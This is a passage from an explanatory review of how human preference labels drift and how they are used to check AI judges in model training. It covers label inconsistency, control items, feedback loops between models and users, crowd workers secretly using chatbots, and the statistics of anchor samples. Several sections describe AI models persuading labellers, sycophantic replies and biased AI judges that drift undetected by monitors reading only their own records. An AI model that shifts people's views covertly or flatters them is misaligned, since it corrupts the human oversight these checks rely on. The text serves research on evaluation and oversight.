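On average, participants changed their choice in a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time at random, two of their answers to the same question will disagree 32% of the time. Even a large number of reversed labels between two rounds would therefore not be evidence that anyone's values had changed.

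But some of the changes were systematic. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models differed more as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary without a pattern. Models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, and the errors for the least stable people increased over time.

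A new judgment may deserve more weight than the old one if people reconsidered how much a patient's criminal record should matter, but not if they were tired. Developers need to treat these cases differently, yet they cannot tell from a record of choices alone why someone's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues do not settle whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination.

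### A gain that disappeared

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show how changes in people's judgments can distort a measure of progress. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, though nobody told the participants it would be repeated.

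After the first round, the team adjusted its AI evaluator to match the participants' ratings, then used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first on a ten-point scale, but the rating of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each participant's change on that idea, the researchers found a difference of −0.156 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

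The paper's title overstates this result. The rise in the unchanged idea was not statistically significant (P = 0.121, confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The interval for the corrected difference also includes the original gain of 0.29, so the adjusted evaluator may have worked. The study does establish that the original comparison could not show whether it had.

Part of the uncertainty came from using only one unchanged idea per person. Individual ratings were so noisy that a change of less than about 4.4 points was not reliable evidence that someone's opinion had changed. Across all 63 participants, the standard error of the average change was about 0.28 points, almost as large as the gain being tested. Using four unchanged ideas per person would have roughly halved the standard error if the noise in each rating were independent.

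Preference labels are partly protected against this kind of drift. If someone becomes more generous and adds half a point to every answer, they still choose the same answer in each pair. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, so greater generosity could explain much of the apparent rise. But people's choices still changed in the kidney study, which used pairs.

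### Repeating control items in every round

The remedy for both kinds of uncertainty is to include control items, which are comparisons whose wording never changes, in every round. In the invented example, suppose that people choose the "settled" answer in 50% of the control pairs in one round and 53% of the same pairs in the next. Among the new assistant's pairs in the second round, they choose it 55% of the time. Without controls, the developer might attribute all five points to the new answers. The controls suggest that three points came from a change in the people and only two from the answers:

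change due to the answers = total change − change in the controls.

A single control pair about meat would be a weak basis for this calculation. The developer needs several pairs for each subject that matters, from easy choices to difficult ones. Showing some pairs twice in the same session, as Keswani and colleagues did, lets the developer estimate how inconsistent people's answers ordinarily are. A change between sessions suggests that people's judgments have moved only if it exceeds this inconsistency. The developer should also keep the control pairs out of training so they remain a fair test of the reward model.

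Repeating a control can affect the answers because people may recognise it or rate it more highly for being familiar. Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out. A developer can check by giving the same controls to new labellers. If returning labellers move towards "settled" answers but newcomers choose them at the old rate, familiarity with the task is a likely explanation. When a control becomes too well known or refers to outdated events, the developer can run the old control and its replacement together for a round before retiring the old one.

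Controls are also reliable only if people's judgments have changed in the same way for old and new answers. If labellers have become suspicious only of long, polished answers, short controls from three years ago will not reveal the change. Adding a few pairs from every new model generation would make the set more representative, and keeping the oldest pairs would still allow comparison with the first round.

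After accurately measuring how people's preferences have changed, a developer can subtract that change to see whether the new assistant is better by the old standard, or leave it in to see whether people now prefer the new assistant. The developer should report both results, since an assistant can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

### When models train on one another's selected answers

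A developer may also train on human choices that it did not collect. If a website publishes the chatbot answers that its users liked best, other companies can train on them. The training data then reflects human choices, but the people who made them may have wanted something different from what the developer wants.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train partly on each other's output. Ferbach and colleagues had earlier found that human selection steers an isolated model towards what people prefer. With two models, more selection can have the opposite effect.

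The simplest cause is a conflict of preferences. Suppose that 40% of the answers selected by one company's users are "settled", compared with 80% at another company. The first company's other training data are evenly split. If 10% of its selected answers come from the second company, 44% of all its selected answers will be "settled", and using more selected data will move its assistant towards its own users' preference. If 60% come from the second company, 64% will be "settled", and using more will move the assistant away from that preference. With these invented numbers, selection backfires once more than a quarter of the selected answers come from the second company.

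Zhang, Wei and Zhang found this pattern in a test with two small image generators, one meant to produce warm colours and the other cool ones. They used a colour formula in place of human choice. Increasing the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60% improved the model by its own standard when no more than 30% of its generated training images came from the other model, but made it worse when the other model supplied a larger share.

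The researchers also argue that selection can backfire even when the selected data favour the desired quality. A change in the first model alters the second, whose output then alters the first, and this feedback can outweigh the original improvement. Their example is a pair of models, described by two-by-two matrices, in which a push towards the desired quality reduces it. The algebra is correct, but with the numbers they chose, repeated training would move the two models further and further from the stable point. The image experiment is therefore better evidence that selection can backfire, though it mainly demonstrates the conflict of preferences.

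In a third test, a small language model meant to summarise long articles was trained only on short passages, and another meant to paraphrase short passages was trained only on long articles. Each improved on the kind of text it was trained on but hardly changed on the kind it was meant for. Similarly, new preferences about cooking or spreadsheets might do little to correct an error about ethics.

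A developer that uses outside data should therefore record who selected each answer as well as who wrote it. If the selectors are unknown, it is safest to leave their choices out of the human share, even if those selectors were certainly people.

### Owners and the public selecting in turn

People also select among a model's answers after its release, when users share some and ignore others. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the long-term result as a game between a model's owner and the public. The owner selects from the model's output and trains the next model on the selection. The public then selects from the new model's output, and its choices are added to the data pool for later rounds.

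What survives depends on how far the two sides agree about the best content:

- If they have the same favourites, everything else disappears. Where they share a single favourite, the model eventually produces nothing else.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. Content that just one side regards as best disappears.
- If their favourites have nothing in common, the owner's survive, and the public's preferences only determine which of them remain.

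Repeated selection by the owner and the public favours the answers they both like. Suppose that both like the same 10% of answers, the owner alone likes 45%, and the public alone likes the other 45%. If each side's selection doubles the odds of the answers it likes, the answers both like double relative to the rest in every round. They make up 78% of answers after five rounds and 99% after ten.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, this kind of selection cannot simultaneously preserve content that only one side regards as best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

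The result rests on assumptions that matter when applying it to preference collection: both sides have fixed preferences, each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and the original data shrink to a negligible share. The owner's advantage also depends on the game's setup, in which the next model learns directly from the owner's selection, while the public's choices only enter the wider dataset. If both selections had the same effect on the next model, it would make little difference who went first.

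Once a model stops producing a kind of answer, selecting among its outputs cannot bring that kind back. Restoring it requires new material, such as the alternatives that people write in a collection round. This is a reason to preserve several acceptable answers to a contested question, even when one is chosen slightly more often.

### Replacing old labels or adding to them

The experiments on alignment collapse are a reason to keep old labels, while the evidence that judgments change is a reason to replace them. The two can be reconciled because keeping a full history helped in an artificial problem where the true values never changed, so old samples could not go out of date. Labels about whether a summary is accurate resemble that problem, but labels about a contested moral question may not.

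*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) provides a simple way to estimate how far an assistant falls behind its user's values when it keeps relying on old judgments. In the paper's model, the assistant's representation of those values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. If the values drift by a steady amount v per step and nothing else affects them, the assistant eventually trails by v/λ. With a drift of one point per step, an assistant that gives new judgments a weight of 25% would eventually trail by four points, and one that gives them a weight of 10% would trail by ten.

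Suppose the developer has 100,000 old human labels, including 5,000 about contested ethical views. Controls show that people's preference for "settled" answers on these views has since moved by three points but has not changed on other subjects. The developer wants its labels to match current judgments.

| Approach | New labels needed | Remaining gap on contested views |
|---|---|---|
| Replace everything | 100,000 | 0 points |
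| Keep everything and add labels on random prompts | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| Keep everything and add labels only on contested views | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| Replace only the labels on contested views | 5,000 | 0 points |

A small random addition hardly helps, because only about 250 of the new labels concern the subject that changed. Replacing the labels on that subject closes the gap with a twentieth of the work of a full collection. To do this, the developer needs enough controls to know which subjects have changed. A developer with no controls from earlier rounds would first have to relabel a sample of old pairs.

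The developer should reserve some of the 5,000 new labels for old pairs, so that the reward model still learns to score the earlier kinds of answer. People could relabel 2,000 old pairs and compare 3,000 new ones. On subjects where judgments have been stable, the developer can keep the old labels and add enough new comparisons to cover new kinds of answer from the latest assistant.

Another option is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new assistant's answers. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this approach to Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama. It requires no new labels, but it works only if the old data contain enough similar answers. If long surveys of the arguments made up 1% of the old answers and half of the new ones, each old example would have to count 50 times, and so would any mistake in its label. If the old data contain no such surveys, weighting can't help, and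 people have to compare the new answers.

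## Whether human judgments are still independent of the models

New human labels can correct an error only if the people who supply them do not already share it. Suppose that labellers in the invented example have themselves come to prefer answers that treat a contested ethical view as settled. A new round of preferences would then confirm the judge's bias, and the provenance records would show, correctly, that people made every label. This is the most serious objection to re-anchoring, and it combines three problems:

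- A model made a label that the developer bought as human.
- A person made the label after a model had persuaded them.
- A person made the label but never had a reliable view of the question.

Closer supervision can stop labellers from handing their work to a chatbot, but it cannot undo a model's influence on labellers it has persuaded, because they are doing the job honestly. It also cannot give labellers a view they don't have.

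### Labels that people sold but models made

Evidence that crowd workers were using language models appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to summarise scientific text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for synthetic text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copying and pasting, reduced that share by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, and summaries from workers asked to avoid models contained fewer essential keywords. A developer that pays for quality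 alone may therefore reward workers who use a chatbot.

Later estimates depend heavily on where workers are recruited. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they flagged nobody in a group they had asked to avoid AI, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. They also could not confirm who had used a model.

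In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed chatbot use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that rate did not detectably rise. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers did not see, or lower, because the study covered only weekly ChatGPT users.

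A rate of 1% would hardly affect most datasets, but a developer that collects preferences has more reason to worry. In 55% of the assisted submissions, the chatbot supplied content for a subjective response, such as an attitude or a preference. Workers were also more likely to use it in longer and better-paid studies, and comparing long answers about ethics takes a long time. Because a few people account for most of the use, the rate in a small team could differ greatly from the average. If ten people split the 5,000 comparisons about contested ethical views equally and two of them pass all of theirs to a chatbot, a model makes 20% of the labels that matter most.

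Those two people would probably get paid. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 for which the instructions visibly prohibited AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing reported seeing model-written responses. Most of the 44 excluded them, but 14% kept them without special treatment.

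A text detector cannot check a choice between answers A and B, because the worker writes no text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares workers' answers with one another after accounting for the labels that a model gives. If a model prefers answer A in 100 pairs, honest labellers will disagree with it on some of them, often the same ones, because they notice similar things. A worker who copies the model and occasionally clicks at random will not share those disagreements. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, and the researchers report that it detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. But it relies on honest labellers noticing things that the model does not, so it could do little to distinguish them from copiers if everyone had come to agree with the model.

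Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many studies, since removing the heaviest 5% of users would have lowered the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. AI companies' contractors appear to do something similar within a project. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contract workers on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI. According to one internal document, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not use detection tools. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. These accounts, mostly from anonymous workers, show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

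Two articles on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, make more serious allegations, all unconfirmed. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) says that some suppliers label the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest, and that some experts merely lend their names to data companies. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) mentions reports of experts endorsing synthetic data. If these claims are true, an expert's name in a provenance record would not prove that the expert had read the example.

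### People whom a model has persuaded

People who don't use a chatbot at work may still bring to their work opinions that a model has influenced. Tomašev and colleagues cite several experiments on whether models influence people's opinions. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

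The experiment with writing assistants is the closest to ordinary use, because people encountered the model's opinions while doing something else. However, a change in someone's stated opinion may not change which of two answers they choose. The experiments make it likely that models can shift labellers' preferences, but a developer would have to measure how much its own assistant has shifted them.

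Even a small movement matters, because the earlier calculation of how human labels limit bias held people's own bias fixed. Suppose instead that in each generation people move a fraction s of the way from their own rate of choosing "settled" answers towards the judge's rate. With a human share h and a judge that adds d points per generation, the judge eventually stays d/(h + s) points ahead of the people, who follow it at a speed of

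s·d/(h + s) points per generation.

Suppose d is 2 points and s is 10%. When people's bias stayed at zero, a human share of 50% held the label bias at 2 points. If their bias can change, then with the same share, both their bias and the judge's keep growing by about 0.33 points per generation. Raising the human share to 100% only slows this growth to 0.18 points per generation.

People also learn from friends, books and experience, which may pull them back toward the 50% standard. If these influences return people a tenth of the way there in each generation, the label bias stops growing. With a human share of 50%, however, it still settles at 6 points, three times as high as before.

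### Labellers without a settled view

Some labellers have no view that a model could change. Contractors for InstructGPT often disagreed with one another, and participants in the kidney study sometimes reversed their own choices within a session. Other labellers may not be trying. One contractor told Cox about ignoring the answers and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst.

Careless labels weaken a real preference but do not usually create a false one. If people prefer an answer 70% of the time and a tenth of the labels are random, the dataset shows a preference of 68%. If that tenth is reversed instead, the dataset shows 66%. An even split stays even in both cases.

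Labellers who have no view do more harm when they rely on the same surface features. Someone who has never thought about the ethics of eating meat still has to choose an answer, and may pick the one that sounds more confident, agrees with the user or is more polished. Suppose that 40% of labellers have no view and choose the "settled" answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident, while the rest split evenly. The labels then favour "settled" answers 54% of the time, which matches the second judge's rate in the invented example even though no model influenced anyone. Under the idealised conditions used earlier to show how training amplifies a preference, with β at 0.1, an assistant trained on these labels would go from writing the two answers equally often to writing the "settled" one 83% of the time.

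Hiring more people of the same kind would reproduce this bias more precisely. More specific instructions may reduce it. Cox reports that some of OpenAI's contractors check whether ChatGPT's replies are too sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with or flatter the user. A developer could similarly ask people which answer describes a moral disagreement more accurately, instead of which is better. But it can write such an instruction only for a fault it already knows about.

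### When preferences and models change together

Labellers' preferences affect the next model, and the next model may affect their preferences. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe the resulting loop in three steps:

1. Users select from the model's outputs. The chance that they choose a particular output is proportional to e^(τr), where r measures how closely it matches their current preferences and τ measures how selective they are. At a τ of 5, users are about 148 times as likely to choose a perfect match (r = 1) as an output with no match at all (r = 0).
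2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture. A share η consists of the selected outputs, and the rest is reference data, meaning real examples with a fixed composition.
3. Users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

When users choose between two outputs, the first step is the Bradley–Terry formula, with τ setting how much a difference in reward matters.

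In a hypothetical example of this loop, a slight difference in users' initial preferences determines both what the model writes and what users come to prefer. The model starts by writing "settled" and "open" answers equally often, and users shown one of each choose the "settled" answer 55% of the time. τ is 5, β is 10%, and the developer trains only on answers that users select from random pairs. After ten rounds, 96% of the model's answers are "settled", and users choose a "settled" answer over an "open" one 85% of the time. If users had initially chosen the "settled" answer 45% of the time, only 4% of the model's answers would have ended up "settled".

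Evenly split reference data weaken this effect. If such data make up half of every training set, the loop can still end with either 64% or 36% of answers "settled". Above about 56%, the only stable outcome is an even split, whatever users preferred at first.

Wei and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Without reference data, each kind of output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that kind and users want only that kind. With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the system reaches it from any starting point. That equilibrium depends on what the reference data contain, so it need not be a good one. In this theory, whoever chooses the reference data also influences what users come to like.

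### How far the proofs and experiments reach

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator with ten categories, including airplanes, cats and ships. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images, and a formula simulating users selected from them. When the generator trained only on selected images and the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When 90% of the training images were real and evenly distributed across the categories, the categories stayed close to equal under either initial preference.

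These were single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the takeover. In three repetitions of the airplane test on a different generator, airplanes made up 58% to 59% of the images after ten rounds.

The proof of a single stable outcome does not cover the stable runs, though. It applies only if

η < 1/(L_p + 2L_w), where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

The two constants limit how strongly one round of training can respond to a change in the model's output or in users' preferences. At the experiment's τ of 5, the formula gives a limit of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the guarantee applies only when the synthetic share is below about one in ten billion. The stable runs used a share of 10%. Even with a τ of 1, the guarantee would apply only below about 0.3%.

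Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case. In the invented example, which also used a τ of 5, synthetic shares of up to 44% led to a single outcome, so the true limit can be far higher than the guaranteed one. For now, the evidence that a practical amount of reference data is enough comes from experiments.

The proof that an early advantage locks in is also narrower than it sounds. For categories with no features in common, it applies only when one of them already makes up more than 87.5% of the model's output, and airplanes began at about 10%.

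The main experiments also barely tested changing preferences. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had 82% of its weight. That preference was extreme, since the simulated users at first wanted only airplanes. The runs therefore mostly show how a strong, nearly fixed preference can come to dominate a generator's output. When the researchers raised β to 0.3, airplanes became dominant more slowly, because users first adapted to output that was still varied.

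Reference data worked less well for text. In an experiment with GPT-2 trained on news articles in four categories, sports rose to over 90% of the output in ten rounds when no reference data was used. Even when 90% of the training articles were real and evenly split among the categories, world news made up only 12% of the output instead of 25%. GPT-2 did not reproduce the mixture it was trained on, although the theory assumes that a model does.

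In an image test by Wei and colleagues, reference data chosen for a particular purpose worked better than data spread evenly. The goal was to keep each of four vulnerable categories at 8% or more of the output. Real images concentrated on those categories achieved this when they made up a third of the training data, while evenly distributed real images failed even when they made up half. This supports directing scarce human labels to contested ethical views, if a developer already knows which views are at risk.

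### When the model is right and people are wrong

People's judgments can improve when they move towards a model's, although the discussion so far has counted any such movement as damage. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If a developer excluded everyone a model had persuaded, it would bring some of those false beliefs back into its data.

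More human labels can make a dataset worse for the same reason. Suppose people choose "settled" answers 10 percentage points more often than the developer's standard allows, while a model judge does so only 2 points more often. Raising the human share from 25% to 75% would then double the labels' bias, from 4 points to 8.

The labels alone cannot show whether people or the judge are closer to the truth. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple result about monitoring AI systems that also applies here. If two histories leave the same record but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Their example is a paper's bibliography, where an invented reference can look exactly like a real one until someone searches for the work. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer "settled" answers after years of using assistants. Their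 labels could be the same whether good arguments had convinced them that some moral questions are easier than they had thought or they had absorbed a model's mistake.

A developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. It can check the new view for factual errors and inconsistencies, as it would a model's answers, and see whether the view holds up against the strongest opposing arguments. But two people can agree on every fact, reason consistently and still disagree about how much an animal's suffering should count.

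### Evidence about what is right, and authority to decide

That remaining disagreement raises the separate question of who should decide what the assistant does. Li and colleagues distinguish the information needed to check whether a system is following its goal from the authority to set or revise that goal. They use "anchor" for any point where either one enters a system, which is broader than an anchor sample. A human judgment can provide information, as evidence of what is right, or authority, as a decision by someone entitled to make it.

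The kidney study illustrates the difference. If a model could predict better than any doctor how long each patient would live with a new kidney, a hospital would have good reason to rely on its predictions. That accuracy would not justify letting the model decide how much a patient's dependent children should count, and someone has to answer for that choice. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a passenger about a discounted fare.

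When the same model persuades many people of a view, their judgments are weaker evidence for it because they are no longer independent. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their average judgment is about as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For example, 1,000 labellers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.1 are about as informative as ten independent labellers.

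A judgment can keep its authority even after persuasion, depending on how the person was persuaded. Voters who change their minds after a debate still have a vote. People who heard both sides and were free to disagree have a much better claim to have decided for themselves than people whom a model misled or steered without their knowledge. If a whole population came to share an assistant's moral view through open argument, people's labels would be weak evidence that the view was true, but they could still be entitled to want assistants that reflect it.

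Li and colleagues conclude that systems serving human purposes need human judgment to authorise and revise those purposes, even if machines perform the routine checks. This follows partly from their definition of a system's goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has set. The conclusion leaves open who should have that authority. Contractors hired by a data company for their speed and accuracy have no obvious claim to decide for a model's users. A developer that wants evidence should look for labellers who know the subject and reached their views independently, but one that wants authority needs people who can speak for those the model affects.

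### Protecting some judgments from the models

One way to find independent judgments is to recruit people who rarely use AI, but they are becoming hard to find. About 63% of the 2,500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed in July 2026 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Those who use it less may also differ in age, work or attitudes to technology, so their labels could differ for reasons unrelated to persuasion. They also talk to people who use models and read what those people write. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people increasingly use words typical of language models, such as "delve". A group with little exposure is therefore more useful for comparison than as a replacement for everyone else. If infrequent and frequent users with similar backgrounds give the same labels, a large effect from direct use is less likely, though both groups may have changed together.

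An easier precaution is to record people's judgments before they see a model's arguments. The developer can randomly assign half of the labellers to say how settled they consider a question, and why, before reading the model's answers, and the other half to do so afterwards. If 50% of the first half and 56% of the second call the question settled, reading the answers probably raised the share by about six points. But this measures only influence within the session. People who discussed the question with a chatbot last month are likely to be in both halves, so the comparison won't reveal how that affected them. Judging first may also lead people to defend their initial view against an argument that should have changed it.

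Deliberating panels can help people who have no settled view. Members spend hours or days on a question, hear opposing arguments and question experts. Organisers can use human-written material and ask members not to consult chatbots while they prepare. But panels are small. Estimating a 50% rate to within about 2 percentage points takes roughly 2,400 independent judgments, while 24 give a margin of about 20 points. Panel members also influence one another, and a confident speaker can sway a group much as a model might. Panels are better suited to writing the standard for contested questions, or deciding a few difficult cases, than to labelling thousands of pairs.

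Archives from before 2022 contain judgments that people made before ChatGPT could influence them. They can't contain comparisons of a new assistant's answers, so the developer would have to infer which answers people in an old survey or debate would have preferred. The archives also preserve the prejudices of their time and leave out people whose opinions nobody collected. Current models may have trained on many of the same texts, which makes the archives a poor hidden test.

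Tomašev and colleagues give a further reason not to use old judgments as a permanent standard. In their model, an assistant pulls its user towards the values it has recorded for that user, which may be out of date. Without social influence or chance, a user whose circumstances change by one point per step, and who closes half of the remaining gap each time, trails by two points. The lag grows to six points if an assistant also pulls the user a fifth of the way towards its record at each step and updates that record by only a tenth of the difference. Tomašev and colleagues call one danger a trust trap, in which the user keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree, even though both have fallen behind the world.

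Tomašev and colleagues also cite philosophical arguments against freezing people's values. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change a person in ways they could not have judged beforehand, and Richard Pettigrew argues that rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and anticipated future values. On either view, a judgment made in 2021 deserves some weight, but it is not more authentic than one made today just because it is older. An archive can show a developer that people's views have changed. A panel that hears the reasons for both the old and new views can then consider whether the change was an improvement.

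## Checking AI feedback against samples of human judgment

A developer that trusts a group of labellers can train a model on their judgments, or hold some back as an anchor sample to compare with a judge model's labels. An anchor sample can be much smaller than a training set, because it only has to show how far the judge has drifted from their judgments. Its usefulness depends on the measure of agreement, the number of labels on each subject, and how often the developer repeats the check. It also compares the judge only with these labellers, who may be biased themselves.

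### Why the judge's own record is not enough

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants its judge to choose as people would, and the judge chooses the "settled" answer in 54% of contested pairs. The judge is accurate if people would also have chosen that answer 54% of the time, but it has drifted by 4 points if they would have chosen it 50% of the time. The prompts, answers, verdicts and training logs could be identical in both cases.

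Li and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies here, so no monitor that reads only the record can be right in both cases. Adding monitors does not help if they all read that record. The developer needs information from outside the record, in this case about what people would have chosen.

The proposition rules out only a monitor that is always right, and only where two such cases can actually occur, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each deployment. A statistical monitor could still detect that the judge's rate of "settled" verdicts had jumped from 52% to 60%. With enough reference labels, the developer could also estimate how often such an alarm is correct, but could not tell from the alarm alone whether the new rate was an error or an improvement.

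Developers can detect some errors without human labels because they already know what a sound judge would do. For example, swapping the order of two answers should not change the verdict. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that other errors stay hidden because comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation. It proposes testing the judge with a few trusted labels, or using a paired design that varies how an answer is presented. The paired design suits features that should not affect the verdict, such as length, but it cannot show how often a judge ought to prefer the "settled" answer.

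### Agreement, chance and direction

The simplest way to compare an AI judge with people is raw agreement, the share of pairs in which both choose the same answer. Raw agreement can be high for trivial reasons. If people prefer the longer answer in 90% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it ignores what the answers say.

Jacob Cohen introduced the usual correction, kappa, in 1960:

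kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would agree if each kept their overall rates but chose without regard to the particular pair. For the judge that always picks the longer answer, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Neither measure shows the direction of the disagreements. The table compares two invented judges on the same 100 contested pairs. People chose the "settled" answer in 50 of them.

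| | Even judge | Slanted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "settled" | 40 | 50 |
| Both chose "open" | 40 | 30 |
| Only the judge chose "settled" | 10 | 20 |
| Only people chose "settled" | 10 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge's rate minus people's rate | 0 points | +20 points |

The slanted judge favours "settled" whenever it disagrees with people, yet it has the same agreement and kappa as the even judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this is the worst case: a judge with agreement rate r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. A developer that relied on agreement alone to keep bias within 2 points would therefore need 98% agreement. The figure to monitor is in the last row of the table, which measures the bias directly.

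A judge's bias can also change with the accuracy of the assistant it scores, even if the judge stays the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of an assistant's answers are correct, this judge passes 60% of them, which overrates the assistant. If 90% are correct, it passes only 84%, which underrates it. The developer can correct for this by estimating both error rates from human labels. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. An anchor sample made from the previous assistant's answers may therefore give the wrong correction for the new assistant.

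### How closely judges have matched people

In an early study, Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback partly by the quality of the finished assistants. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the assistant trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. For harmless dialogue, both assistants improved on the starting model, which gave harmless answers 64% of the time.

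The other evidence was how often the judge's labels matched existing human labels, on 3,000 to 4,000 examples for each task. For summaries, the researchers kept only pairs where the human labeller had reported high confidence. Those are probably the easiest pairs, so the result is weak evidence about cases where people disagree. The measure also treated a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference, although the reward model was trained on the percentages. A judge could therefore become much more certain about contested views without changing its agreement score.

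Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected their AI judges, especially the smaller ones, so they asked for each verdict twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They also combined human and AI labels but saw no improvement over human labels alone. They used PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old.

More recent judges have smaller biases of this kind, but not negligible ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on one dataset. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the MiniMax models. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, though this is only an association based on eight judges and one dataset. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that strong judges, including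 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

A judge's instructions can also bias its scores. Developers often put a few labelled examples in the judge's prompt, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced set of examples could inflate the scores but not lower them. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual items. The experiment used a single judge that accepted or rejected answers, so the findings may not apply to judges that compare two answers.

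A panel of AI judges is a weaker substitute for people when the judges tend to make the same errors. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that judges' errors are not independent, and gives a formula for the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the same majority would be right only 82% of the time. Judges that share a lineage may well have correlated errors, and a panel whose members all learned the same value error would repeat it.

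### How many human labels a check needs

The size of an anchor sample follows from the precision the developer wants. For a rate p and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of independent human labels is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating a rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,401 labels. A margin of 5 points takes 385, and a margin of 10 points takes 97.

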